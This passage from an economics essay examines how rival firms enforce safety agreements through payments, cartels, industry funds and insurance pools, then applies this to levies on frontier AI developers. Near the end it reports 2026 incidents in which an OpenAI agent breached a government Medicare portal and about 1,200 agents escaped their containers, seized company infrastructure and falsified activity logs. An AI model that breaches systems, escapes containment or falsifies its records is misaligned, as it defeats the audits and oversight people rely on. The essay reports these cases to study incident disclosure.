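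The improvement is much larger when the evidence is poor. With *q* = 0.075 and *f* = 0.05, no punishment that hurts both firms equally can sustain any gain from cooperation. A payment of 40 from the flagged firm to its rival can sustain the full gain if δ is at least 0.95. However, each firm would pay ten times its normal profit in one period out of twenty, which few firms could afford and few investors would like.

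Payments also remove most of the temptation to forgive, because the firm due to receive 4 after a false alarm wants the money. If the false alarm instead required both firms to take shortcuts, both would want to drop the matter.

Goldlücke and Kranz (2012), in *Infinitely repeated games with public monitoring and monetary transfers*, showed that players who see the same evidence and can pay each other can achieve any payoffs that an equilibrium based on that evidence could give them, while choosing the same actions in every period of normal play. The payments replace the complicated sequences of rewards and punishments that would otherwise be needed. Jonathan Levin had proved in *Relational Incentive Contracts* (2003) that such stationary arrangements are optimal for a class of dealings between an employer and a worker.

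In Goldlücke and Kranz's scheme, the players punish a refusal to pay for one period and then let the offender restore cooperation by paying. In the running example, both firms could take shortcuts for one period, after which the firm that refused would again owe 4. Refusing saves the firm 4 today, but next period it forgoes 2 of profit and still has to pay the 4. It pays at once if 6δ ≥ 4, so this milder punishment works for the same discount factors as permanent shortcuts, 2/3 and above.

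*The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* (Levine, Fudenberg and Maskin, 1994) gives conditions under which firms can do the same without money, by favouring one another in later play. If players are patient enough, an equilibrium can give them any feasible payoffs that leave each better off than the others could force it to be. The central condition is that a deviation by one player never produces the same pattern of public evidence as a deviation by another. The players can then shift future payoffs from the likely offender to the others.

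For A and B, this would take far more patience than payments do. The only way A can favour B through its conduct is to stay safe while B takes a shortcut, in which case A loses 5 and B gains only 1. This also allows the shortcuts that the agreement was supposed to prevent. With money, A can give B 4 by giving up 4.

### When the sign does not say who

Payments between the firms lose this advantage if the only evidence is a shared sign. This is the budget-balance problem of group charges, and repetition does not solve it. To deter both firms, each must lose 4 after the sign, so neither can receive the combined 8.

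The firms could give the 8 to a charity or another outsider with no influence over the evidence. Each would lose 0.2 a period on average, the same as if they punished each other with shortcuts. Goldlücke and Kranz derive this loss for a noisy Prisoner's Dilemma in an earlier version of their article (Goldlücke and Kranz, 2010). They also show that when mutual defection is the worst punishment either player can face, destroying money has no advantage over a lottery that sometimes ends cooperation.

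Their model also covers firms that have both kinds of evidence. Suppose A and B each have an individual sign with the usual error rates and also see accidents at the rates in the table above. If δ is at least 2/3, they should ignore the accidents and have flagged firms pay 4, in which case A and B lose nothing.

Less patient firms cannot commit to paying that much. They can instead have a flagged firm pay its rival 2.86, and have both firms give up 2.86 after an accident. A shortcut then adds (0.25 + 0.10) × 2.86 = 1 to a firm's expected costs. Cooperation is worth 3.94, and a discount factor of about 0.60 is enough to sustain it. The collective punishment makes up for what the firms cannot be trusted to pay each other.

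### Evidence that only a rival has seen

So far both firms have seen the same sign. In practice, A might hear from a former employee of B that B skipped its tests, and nobody else would know. The firms can use this evidence only if A reports it.

If B has to pay A 4 whenever A reports a sign, A will report one in every period. B then pays 4 whether or not it was safe, so the payment deters nothing. B will accuse A in every period too, so the payments cancel and both firms take shortcuts. In a milder case, A occasionally sees a real sign but adds a false one when it needs the money.

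Two articles from 1998, Olivier Compte's *Communication in Repeated Games with Imperfect Private Monitoring* and Michihiro Kandori and Hitoshi Matsushima's *Private Observation, Communication and Collusion*, explain how to make a player's payoff independent of its own report, so that it has no reason to lie. With only two firms, this means that the money B pays after A's report must go to an outsider. A then gains nothing by accusing B falsely, but each firm loses an average of 0.2 a period. As a result, the firms do no better with private evidence that identifies the offender than with a public sign that does not.

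With a third firm, C, the group can avoid that loss. If C reports on A, A's payment can go to B, and A and B can report on the others in the same way. The money never goes to the firm that made the report, and all of it stays in the group.

Compte also let players save up their evidence and reveal it only after several periods. As with the two-period reviews, players cannot adjust their conduct to the evidence because they do not yet know how it looks. As a result, players lose money by mistake less often after a report.

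C's indifference is a weak reason to expect an honest report. C has no reason to lie about A, but it also has no reason to tell the truth or spend money finding it out. If B stands to receive 4 after C's report, B can offer C 1 for a false report and keep 3. A could likewise pay C to say nothing. If C competes with A outside the arrangement, C may also gain from A having less money.

If B and C both watch A, the firms could strengthen the incentive by penalising them when their reports disagree. But two observers who always report that nothing happened never disagree, so the penalty works only if they expect each other to be honest, or if somebody independently checks a few of the reports. An outside inspector with a fixed salary is probably better.

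### How price-fixing cartels paid each other

Cartels provide the best field evidence on payments between rivals who can't enforce their agreements in court. Members agree to keep prices high, but each can gain by secretly undercutting the others. Harrington and Skrzypacz (2011), in *Private Monitoring and Communication in Cartels*, used European Commission decisions to describe how two cartels dealt with this problem in the early 1990s.

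The five main producers of lysine, an additive for animal feed, set a sales quota for each firm. For 1992, the worldwide quota was 73,500 tons for the Japanese company Ajinomoto and 48,000 for the American company Archer Daniels Midland. Each firm telephoned or mailed its sales figures to an Ajinomoto executive, Kanji Mimoto, who prepared monthly "scorecards" that the firms received at quarterly meetings. A firm that had sold more than its quota had to buy lysine from firms that had sold less.

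The citric acid cartel allocated market shares instead of tonnages. Its members reported their sales every month to an executive of Hoffmann-La Roche, and independent Swiss auditors checked the figures. A firm that exceeded its share in one year had to buy from the others in the next. In November 1991, the members decided that Haarmann and Reimer had to buy 7,000 tons from ADM, and it seems to have done so.

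Buying from a rival at a price above its cost has the same effect as paying it directly. Such purchases also attract less suspicion than a cheque, because firms in these industries often bought from one another. Harrington's survey *How Do Cartels Operate?*, which covers about 20 European Commission decisions from 2000 to 2004, found that cartels monitored sales more than prices and used these purchases as compensation.

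Under the International Steel Agreement of 1926, a country paid $4 into a common fund for every ton above its quota, and a country that fell short received $2 a ton from the fund. The agreement did not specify what would happen if a country refused to pay. Harrington and Skrzypacz assume that members of any cartel understand that refusing to pay could end the cartel.

Members of these cartels reported their own sales, so the danger was under-reporting rather than false accusation. Ajinomoto hid 3,500 tons of lysine from the cartel's auditors, and another member, Cheil, said it had given the others misleading figures. Auditors can check reported sales against invoices, but a firm cannot prove that it made no other sales. Similarly, in safety work, a firm can document the tests it ran more easily than it can show that it took no shortcuts elsewhere.

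Harrington and Skrzypacz's model addresses why members reported honestly as often as they seem to have done. Each firm pays the others an amount *z* for every unit it reports selling. Total demand does not depend on price, so one firm can sell more only if another sells less. With two firms and *z* = 1, winning a sale from the rival costs a firm 2, because it pays 1 and no longer receives 1. This removes the incentive to undercut, and their 2007 article showed that the payments are enough to sustain cooperation if every firm can see the others' sales.

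When sales are secret, a firm would undercut its rivals and leave the extra sales out of its report. If members knew the size of the market, they would notice that the reported total fell short of it. They would not know who had lied, but they could punish everyone. But if demand is uncertain, a low total might also come from a weak market. The model therefore makes the cartel more likely to collapse as the reported total falls, so a firm that hides a sale saves *z* but puts future profits at risk.

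The cartel then faces the same problem as in Green and Porter, because weak demand can set off a collapse even when every report is true. If its members are patient, a collapse in any one period is very unlikely, but the cartel still loses value.

Honest reporting also requires that demand not vary too much. In one version of the model, if every level of demand within a range is equally likely, the highest must be less than *n*/(*n* − 2) times the lowest, where *n* is the number of firms. That limit is three times the lowest level for three firms, but only about 1.67 times for five, as in the lysine cartel. Harrington and Skrzypacz think this condition is realistic for commodities, where most changes in demand are predictable. Because the limit tightens as the number of firms grows, it is another reason to expect self-reporting to work less well in larger groups.

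The two cartels largely succeeded by their own standards. Production in the citric acid cartel stayed very close to the plan, and the lysine agreement mostly held despite the hidden sales. In another cartel, for carbonless paper, the reported figures later proved accurate. These cases are good evidence that rivals can enforce payments on each other without a court. But the authorities discovered these cartels, so they may not be typical, and sales are much easier to count than precautions.

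Both cartels lasted until mid-1995. The lysine cartel was brought down by an informer, not a dispute over quotas. Mark Whitacre, an ADM executive, had been secretly recording its meetings for the FBI since 1992, and agents searched the company's offices in June 1995. The next year, ADM pleaded guilty to fixing the prices of both lysine and citric acid and paid a $100 million fine. Secrecy had also limited how well the cartels could monitor their members, because any auditor or written record could expose them. Firms with a lawful agreement on safety could publish their reports and invite inspectors in, and an employee who disclosed violations would strengthen the agreement.

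## Building a common fund that firms will join and that changes their conduct

Firms with nothing to hide can pay into a common fund and hire people to run it, instead of disguising payments to one another as purchases. The fund could hold deposits that a firm loses if it takes a shortcut, insure members against their own losses, compensate outsiders after an accident, or pay for research and inspections that all members use, but only some of these uses make a firm more careful.

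### What each use of the money does to the payoffs

The table applies the four uses to the running example. For the insurance, suppose a firm has an accident of its own in 2 per cent of periods if it operates safely and in 12 per cent if it takes a shortcut, and that each accident costs it 20. The original payoffs already include those losses. Premiums and contributions are flat, so a firm pays the same whether or not it takes a shortcut.

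| What the fund does | T | R | P | S | Gain from defecting | Cost of cooperating alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fund | 5 | 4 | 2 | −1 | 1 | 3 |
| Keeps a deposit of 2 if a firm takes a shortcut | 3 | 4 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Insures firms' own losses for a premium of 0.4 | 7 | 4 | 4 | −1 | 3 | 5 |
| Compensates outsiders for a contribution of 0.5 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 1.5 | −1.5 | 1 | 3 |
| Makes safe conduct cheaper by 2 through research, for a contribution of 0.5 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | −1 | 1 |

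The deposit lowers T and P, as a tax on shortcuts would, provided the fund can reliably identify which firms took them. Its advantage over a tax or fine is that the fund already holds the money.

Insurance makes firms less careful because they no longer pay for the accidents their shortcuts cause. Before the premium, it adds 2.4 to the payoff from a shortcut but only 0.4 to the payoff from safe conduct, so mutual safe conduct now requires a tax of 3 instead of 1. A premium of 0.4 also covers the claims only if both firms are safe. If both take shortcuts, the fund has to charge 2.4, and each firm is back to earning 2. Insurance can also turn a Stag Hunt into a Prisoner's Dilemma. In the earlier Stag Hunt, where T was 3, a lone shortcut earned a firm 1 less than mutual safe conduct, but with this insurance it would earn 1 more.

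Economists call this problem moral hazard. The fund can reduce it by covering only part of each loss. If it covers half, the gain from defecting is 2 instead of 3. The fund can also raise a firm's premium after a shortcut. An increase of 2 restores the original incentives, but the increase has to be larger if the fund must rely on unreliable warning signs.

If a fund compensates injured outsiders from flat contributions, the firms' choices don't change, because a firm's contribution is the same whatever it does. The victims still benefit, especially if the firm responsible has no money. But if the firm responsible would otherwise have had to compensate them itself, the fund insures it against liability, and it will take less care.

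Research that makes precautions cheaper raises R and S, like a subsidy, and members can share the cost. But a discovery that raises everybody's sales by the same amount does not change the choice between safety and shortcuts, and equipment that limits the damage from an accident may make shortcuts more attractive. *Changing Business as Usual* (2011), a chapter of the US presidential commission's report on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, describes how four oil companies committed $1 billion after the spill to a joint company that would collect oil from blown-out wells. Such equipment protects the coast, but it also makes a blowout less costly for the driller. The commission was more worried that the funding would stop, because the industry had promised research on cleaning up spills after the Exxon Valdez disaster of 1989 and then lost interest.

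Shared inspections don't change the payoffs by themselves, but better evidence lets a smaller fine deter shortcuts.

### How American nuclear operators share their risks

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 provides compensation for the public after a reactor accident. Each site carries $500 million of private liability insurance, the most it can buy, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). If the damage exceeds that, the owners of all large U.S. reactors share the excess equally by paying "deferred premiums". The Code of Federal Regulations' *Provisions Applicable Only to Applicants and Licensees Other Than Federal Agencies*, as it stood in August 2026, limits these to $158.026 million per reactor per accident and $24.714 million in any one year. At that rate, an owner would need seven years to pay the full amount.

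The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* (2025) counts 95 reactors in the pool, which could therefore raise about $15 billion. If a court finds that this may not be enough, owners could owe up to 5 per cent more. Congress would then have to decide whether to provide further relief.

If an accident does $5 billion of damage, private insurance pays the first $500 million, and the owners of all 95 reactors split the rest equally, at about $47 million per reactor. The owner of the reactor that had the accident pays no more for it than another owner pays for a reactor with a perfect record. For each extra dollar of damage, the responsible owner pays only about one cent per reactor it owns, so this group charge gives an operator very little reason to take care.

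The scheme is better at ensuring that somebody pays. The statute, which OpenJurist reproduces, requires all operators of large reactors to take part and to show every year that they could pay, for example with a bond, a letter of credit or government securities in escrow. If an owner refuses to pay, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can pay on its behalf, claim its property and eventually suspend its licence. These deposits and bonds guarantee a debt, and an owner does not forfeit them for cutting corners. The worst US accident, the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, cost the insurers about $71 million, roughly half of what the first layer of insurance then provided.

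An accident also damages the operator's own site. Since Three Mile Island, the NRC has required at least $1.06 billion of insurance per site to pay for stabilizing and decontaminating it. Only Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual company owned by the operators it insures, sells this cover. AM Best, which rates insurers' finances, notes that NEIL can charge each member ten times its annual premium if it needs more money. For the South Texas plant, NEIL's *Primary Property and Decontamination Liability Insurance Policy* (2014) set the annual premium at $4.785 million and the possible extra charge at $47.85 million.

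Insurance of this kind would make firms less careful if the premium were flat. Insurers usually vary premiums according to a customer's past claims, but severe nuclear accidents are too rare for that. McClure, in *An Actuarial Note on Experience Rating Nuclear Property Insurance*, observed that by the end of 1971 insurers had earned about $47 million in premiums and incurred nearly $15 million in losses and related expenses. A single accident could have cost them more than twice all the premiums they had ever collected. NEIL instead adjusts its premiums using the results of inspections by another industry body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

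The operators founded INPO nine months after Three Mile Island. According to *Changing Business as Usual*, in 2011 a team of about 20 inspected each site every two years, spending two weeks there and several more on preparation and review. A third of the team were permanent INPO staff, and the rest were on loan from companies in the industry other than the one being inspected. INPO gave each site a grade from 1 to 5. About 40 per cent received a 1, and 10 to 15 per cent a 3 or 4. A 5 led to a shutdown, but INPO had not given one since the late 1980s.

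Once a year, INPO's president gathered the companies' chief executives in a private room and revealed every site's grade. Anyone whose site had a 4 had to explain it on the spot. NEIL charged sites with top grades lower premiums. Its staff could read the grades at INPO's office but not take copies.

The discount probably matters less than it seems. South Texas paid less than $5 million a year for the policy, which is the most a better grade could have saved it. At $40 a megawatt-hour, a 1,000-megawatt reactor earns nearly $1 million a day, so skipping a week-long shutdown for repairs could bring in more than the entire premium.

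NEIL can make a much stronger threat. It requires members to belong to INPO or prove that they have equivalent oversight, and its board would quickly discuss withdrawing cover from a company that left INPO. No company had left by 2011. Nobody else sells the insurance that the NRC demands, so a company without it would struggle to keep its plants open.

INPO could also call on the government. Starting in December 1984, its inspectors found serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where some employees were asleep on the job. INPO was not satisfied with the owner's response, and its concerns prompted the NRC to order a shutdown. An industry panel then condemned the owner's restart plan, and several top executives lost their jobs.

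### Why one plant's accident threatened them all

The title of *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994), the main study of INPO, refers to the operators' dependence on one another. People in the industry recalled that before Three Mile Island, each company had behaved like an "island unto itself". The companies learned from the accident that the public and the government would hold any plant's mistakes against the whole industry. The companies also shared the cost of damage to the public, and later the losses of their mutual insurer.

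In the running example, a shortcut by B now hurts A more, so A's payoffs S and P both fall. If they fall equally, A has no more reason than before to be careful at its own plant, but it has a good reason to pay for someone to watch B. Shared danger can therefore explain why the companies funded INPO, but it took inspections, premiums and the NRC to make each one careful.

According to *Changing Business as Usual*, in the three decades after INPO was founded, plants ran more efficiently and had far fewer automatic emergency shutdowns, and the rate of collective radiation accidents fell to a sixth of its 1980s level. INPO probably contributed, but nobody can say how much, because every operator joined, leaving no outsiders for comparison, and government rules and inspections were changing over the same years.

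The absence of disasters is even weaker evidence. If the risk of a severe accident is 1 in 30,000 per reactor per year, 100 reactors have a 90 per cent chance of running for 30 years without one. If the risk is ten times as high, they still have a 37 per cent chance.

A good record also doesn't show whether the industry's standards are strict enough, because a plant could follow every industry best practice and still lack a precaution that all the companies preferred not to buy. After Three Mile Island, European regulators began to require filters that remove radioactivity from gas vented out of an overheated reactor building. Physics Today's *The past and future of nuclear regulation* explains that the US industry thought the filters too expensive, and that neither American nor Japanese regulators required them. At Fukushima in 2011, unfiltered gas contaminated land and forced about 100,000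 people to move away for years. The NRC's staff later estimated that such filters would cost $15 million to $20 million per reactor.

### A programme without penalties

American chemical manufacturers faced similar pressure after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. Polls showed that most people did not distinguish between chemical companies. At the end of the decade, the industry's main trade association made its members adopt Responsible Care, a set of codes with more than 100 management practices. The codes required firms to reduce their waste continuously but did not specify by how much. Members assessed their own progress, and in the first decade the association expelled no one for falling short.

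King and Lenox tested whether this was enough in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used the toxic emissions reports that US law requires from larger plants, covering 3,606 chemical plants and about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each of 246 chemicals by its toxicity and estimated a plant's expected emissions from its size, its branch of the industry and the year. Each plant's score was the gap between its actual and expected emissions, and each firm's score was the average for its plants, weighted by size.

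Larger firms, better-known firms, and firms with dirtier plants than their competitors were more likely to be members of Responsible Care. From 1990 to 1996, members improved on this last measure more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox allowed for permanent differences between firms, the gap was no longer statistically significant. But that test can detect an effect only from firms that joined or left during the period, and membership grew only from 130 to 160. The findings don't firmly establish that Responsible Care slowed its members' improvement, but they contain no sign that it helped.

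They are also compatible with the industry becoming much cleaner. Total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the decade, and non-members began to improve faster after 1990. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn outside attention to firms that had not joined. They also mention that members might look dirtier because they reported emissions more accurately.

Later research on the programme's early years found more mixed results. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) compared 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001 and tried to correct for the kind of firm that joins. It estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent. But *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) found that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a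 year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69 per cent, though a different statistical method put the reduction at only 0.66 accidents.

One possible reason for the difference is that an accident injures a firm's own workers and wrecks its own equipment, while most of the harm from routine pollution falls on other people. Advice from other members helps a firm that already wants to prevent accidents, but it does little to get a reluctant firm to pay for cleaner air.

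Outsiders had trouble checking what members did. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) reports that a campaign group called 192 facilities in 1992 with nine questions about policies that members had promised to make public. Only 58 per cent responded, and 17 per cent of those answered every question. From 2005, the association required each member to have outside auditors certify its management practices every three years.

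Certification had little visible effect. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, found no statistically discernible effect on emissions from 821 plants between 1996 and 2010. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities over the same years. Both studies could have missed a modest benefit. But the auditors certified procedures, and a firm with good procedures and high emissions did not have to pay anyone.

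King and Lenox, who drew on Rees's work, gave three reasons why they thought INPO had succeeded and Responsible Care had not: INPO covered fewer companies, regulation limited competition between them, and the NRC was ready to punish them. A company that can't take its rivals' customers has less to gain from a shortcut. INPO's methods might therefore work less well in an industry where being first to market is very profitable, even with the same inspectors and meetings of chief executives.

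### When premiums follow risk

US deposit insurance is a common fund that began charging members according to their risk. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation repays a failed bank's depositors up to a limit, using premiums from all insured banks. For almost 60 years, every bank paid the same rate per dollar of deposits, so a bank could make riskier loans without paying more for its insurance. After a wave of bank failures in the 1980s, Congress ordered risk-based premiums. From 1993, the rate ranged from 23 to 31 cents per $100 of deposits, depending on a bank's capital and its supervisors' confidential rating. For a bank with $1 billion in deposits, that was a difference of up to $800,000 a year.

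A legal limit on charges then accidentally undid much of this. By 1996 the fund had reached its target size, and the law no longer let it charge banks in the best category. More than nine in ten banks paid nothing for most of the next decade, and they could take more risk without paying more as long as they stayed in that category. Congress changed the rules again in the mid-2000s. A fund with more money than it needs can avoid the problem by still charging riskier members more and returning the surplus in equal rebates. With thousands of members, only a negligible share of any one member's payment comes back to it through the rebate.

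### Why firms stay out

A firm that stays out of the fund benefits from the members' restraint without paying for it. Suppose ten firms each decide whether to take a precaution that costs 3.5 and gives every firm, including the one that takes it, a benefit of 1. No firm would take the precaution alone, because it would lose 2.5, but if all ten took it, each would gain 6.5 after costs.

Suppose some of the firms form a fund whose members do whatever is best for them jointly. Three members would not take precautions, because each precaution costs 3.5 and brings the three of them only 3. Four members would, and they would get 0.5 each while the six outsiders got 4 each. None of the four gains by leaving, because the other three would then stop taking precautions and everyone would get nothing. But a fifth firm would not join, because its payoff would fall from 4 to 1.5. The fund would stay at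 four members even if there were a hundred firms.

Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, studied this problem for countries, which no outside authority can force to keep a treaty. In one of his models, countries decide whether to sign, and in the other, they deal with each other repeatedly. In both, agreements achieve little when many countries share the resource.

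One remedy is a clause under which the agreement takes effect only if enough firms join. If all ten must sign, a firm that refuses gets nothing, so it does better by signing and getting 6.5. But the other nine could earn 5.5 each by going ahead without the holdout. If the tenth firm expects them to waive the clause, it will stay out and get 9.

Requiring fewer members creates a different problem, because every firm would rather stay out. If eight members are enough, each gets 4.5, while each of the two outsiders gets 8. In the experiment in *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Agreements*, players voted on how many members an agreement needed. Voting worked very well when the best outcome required everyone to take part. When it required only some of them, players often blocked agreements that would have been profitable, perhaps because they resented the free riders.

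The fund can also penalize firms that stay out. In the example, a firm outside a working fund saves 3.5 and gives up a benefit of 1, so a penalty above 2.5 would bring it in. For a treaty, the penalty might be a restriction on trade. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, argued that a climate treaty has to enforce participation as well as compliance, but warned that strong trade restrictions may lack credibility and legitimacy. These restrictions also hurt the countries that impose them. Governments can bring in firms more easily by making membership a condition of a licence, as the United States does for large reactors.

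Benefits reserved for members also attract firms, but often those with worse conduct. In the insurance example, a careful firm expects to lose 0.4 a period and a careless one 2.4. If half of the members are careless, a flat premium has to be 1.4 to cover expected losses. Careful firms then pay 1 more than they expect to lose, and may prefer to bear the risk themselves. If they leave, the premium rises to 2.4 and only careless firms remain, a problem economists call adverse selection. The dirtier firms in Responsible Care may have joined for a similar reason, since membership gave them a good reputation they had not earned.

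Charging each firm according to its risk keeps careful firms in the fund and gives careless ones a reason to change, but only to the extent that inspectors can measure the risk. Compulsory membership also keeps careful firms in, but it does not make careless ones change.

### Keeping the fund out of the wrong hands

The firms that know most about the risks are usually the ones with most to gain from controlling the fund. Established companies could demand a deposit that a newcomer can't raise, or write standards around the equipment they already own. Raising liability for accidents can also protect the largest firms from competition, if only they can afford the insurance. After Deepwater Horizon, Congress considered raising the $75 million cap on what an offshore operator owes in damages for a spill, possibly to $10 billion. The plan stalled partly because smaller companies, which had their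 own interest in keeping the cap, said they couldn't afford the insurance.

The opposite danger is that inspectors go easy on the companies that pay them. Critics at the Union of Concerned Scientists have raised this worry about INPO. *Changing Business as Usual* advised the oil industry to keep its safety body separate from its main trade association, which had long lobbied against stricter rules.

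An industry body may also lead the government to relax its oversight too early. Li and Khanna (2018), in *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?*, found that Responsible Care members received fewer planned safety inspections than other firms, and possibly more lenient ones. If this lowers the detection rate, fines must be larger to deter shortcuts.

Competition law restricts what rivals can do through a fund. It generally allows them to agree on safety standards, but not on prices or on how much each will sell. Cases in between are harder to judge, such as when members use safety meetings to exchange sales plans, or "pace" their products in a way that mainly keeps prices up. A court is also likely to be suspicious if competitors jointly shut a rival out of something it needs to stay in business, such as insurance. King and Lenox mention antitrust rules as one reason the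 chemical association could do little to penalize its members.

Penalties are therefore safer when someone other than a competitor imposes them. INPO's inspectors grade a plant, but an insurer sets the premium and a public agency controls the licence. A fund can also let only its own staff see detailed information about each firm, and publish the standards and the totals. King and Lenox concluded that effective penalties may have to come from "informed outsiders", who know enough to judge a firm and gain nothing by judging it wrongly.

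### Four questions to ask about a fund

- **What triggers a payment?** It has to be something that a shortcut makes more likely. Membership fees fail this test, and so does a certificate that a firm can keep whatever harm it does.
- **Who observes the trigger?** The observer needs access to the firm and should earn the same whether or not it finds a problem. A firm that reports on itself will leave things out, and a rival may add some.
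- **Who keeps the money?** If a firm gets part of its own payment back, the payment deters it less. If the money goes to whoever reports the violation, there will be too many reports. When a charge falls on every member, budget balance may require the money to leave the group.
- **Who may leave, and when?** A firm should not be able to resign just before a bill arrives. Shipowners' mutual insurers, which can ask members for more money after a bad year, usually charge a departing member a "release call" towards claims that are still open. One of the 95 reactors in the Price-Anderson pool, at San Onofre in California, no longer operates but is still liable for its share.

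| | Trigger | Observer | Who gets the money | Leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price-Anderson deferred premiums | Public damage above $500 million at any reactor | Insurers and courts | Victims | Not open to operators of large reactors |
| NEIL | Annual premium that depends partly on INPO's grade; extra charge after heavy losses | INPO's inspectors and NEIL's engineers | Members with damaged plants | Allowed, but no other insurer sells the required cover |
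| Responsible Care | None | The firm itself; outside auditors since 2005 | Nobody | Allowed |
| US deposit insurance | Regular premium that depends on the bank's risk | Bank supervisors | Customers of failed banks | Only by giving up insured deposits |

Of these four, only deposit insurance makes riskier members pay more towards losses to people outside the industry. NEIL's premiums reflect the risk to the operators' own property, and each plant owes the same amount for harm to the public, however safe it is.

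## Judging levies and funds for frontier AI developers

By December 2026, the leading AI developers had agreed to outside audits, but none had to pay anything if the auditors found a problem. On 29 September, executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers in the accord: internal controls on what models can do, a team that checks those controls, an independent outside auditor, and a committee of independent directors. The accord is voluntary. President Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

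The accord also sets no limit on how fast the companies develop AI. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), officials and the companies agreed on 3 December that each company would hire an external auditor by 31 December and have minimum standards for its internal controls by 31 January 2027. Each company will also "aim" to have its board committee review compliance by that January date.

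A second arrangement would have its own funding. In July, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an American body that would test the most powerful systems before release, modelled on FINRA, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body* quotes his view that the funding should be "substantial" and come mostly from industry, but he named no sum. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic first wanted federal oversight, but Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. The companies then planned to launch the authority without the government by early 2027. It would set standards for testing models, reporting incidents and certifying auditors. Nobody has said what it could do to a company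 that ignored them, and it had apparently not launched by early December.

Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to who would write them. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing law already leaves room for collective safety work, so the companies may not need an exemption. A body that sets tests can answer Gomez's charge more easily than one that limits how much research its members may do.

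The companies already have one pooled fund. In October 2023 their industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, announced an AI Safety Fund to pay for outside research, with a little over $10 million from four companies and several philanthropic donors. A company's contribution does not depend on its conduct, so the fund gives no company a reason to avoid shortcuts.

### What a levy could be tied to

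| Basis of the levy | Who can see it | How a laboratory could avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Total computing power | Chipmakers, cloud companies, electricity suppliers | Rent machines abroad or through other firms |
| Share of computing power used to make models more capable | Mainly the laboratory | Record the work as customer service or safety research |
| Spending on safety | The laboratory and, if it must keep records, a tax agency | Relabel ordinary product development |
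| Audit results | The auditor and whoever receives the report | Choose a lenient auditor, or prepare only for what it checks |
| Incidents | Often only the laboratory, until it reports them | Report late, or avoid looking |

Total computing power, or compute, is the easiest of these to measure, because data centres are large and few companies make the most advanced chips. But a laboratory pays the same charge on each chip whether it uses the chip to test a model for dangerous behaviour or to train the model's successor. The charge therefore reduces the laboratory's size without directly making it more careful.

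A levy on capability research would come closer to targeting the conduct that matters, but it would be hard to assess because the same chips serve customers, train new models and run safety tests, often within the same hour. An inspector can count the chips from outside but needs the laboratory's own logs to see how they were used. Even with accurate logs, people could dispute what counts as capability research, because techniques that make a model follow instructions more reliably also make it a better product.

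Audits can use several kinds of evidence at once, but under the accord each company hires its own auditor, and an auditor that wants to be rehired has a reason to be lenient. That reason would be weaker if the planned authority both certified auditors and assigned them to companies. State law will add some outside evidence. Tam's *United States* lists a California law, in force since January 2026, that requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents; a New York law that takes effect in January 2027; and an Illinois requirement for annual independent audits from 2028. Several bills in Congress would go further, but none has passed.

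### How long the incidents of 2026 stayed hidden

Incidents are an appealing basis for a levy because they are harmful in themselves and point to a particular company, but during 2026 outsiders often learned of them only when the developer chose to tell them. In June, an OpenAI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) breached an Australian government portal for Medicare data. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that the government, which owned the system, did not hear about the breach until September.

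A company may not know either. *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης* (Trager, 2026), the Greek version of an essay for Foreign Affairs, describes how about 1,200 OpenAI agents escaped their digital containers that spring and took over part of the company's infrastructure. They also found a way to falsify their activity records, which an auditor would normally rely on.

These cases don't give a detection rate, because nobody knows how many incidents remain undisclosed. They do show that fining companies for disclosed incidents would mostly penalize disclosure. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all published incidents in 2026, when the only penalty was embarrassment. If each report had also brought a $1 billion fine, some would probably have searched less thoroughly for incidents or waited longer to report them. Sam Altman of OpenAI says that accidents are unavoidable and that the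 industry needs a culture of transparent reporting, which such a fine would undermine.

A levy on late reporting would avoid this. A company could report an incident within, say, three days and pay nothing for the report, but it would pay heavily if somebody else discovered the incident or the logs showed that staff had known for months. The reasoning is the same as for reducing the penalties of offenders who confess. Deterring the shortcut that led to the incident would require a separate penalty based on what inspectors find, but the levy would improve the evidence on which every other penalty depends.

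### How much racing a levy would have to outweigh

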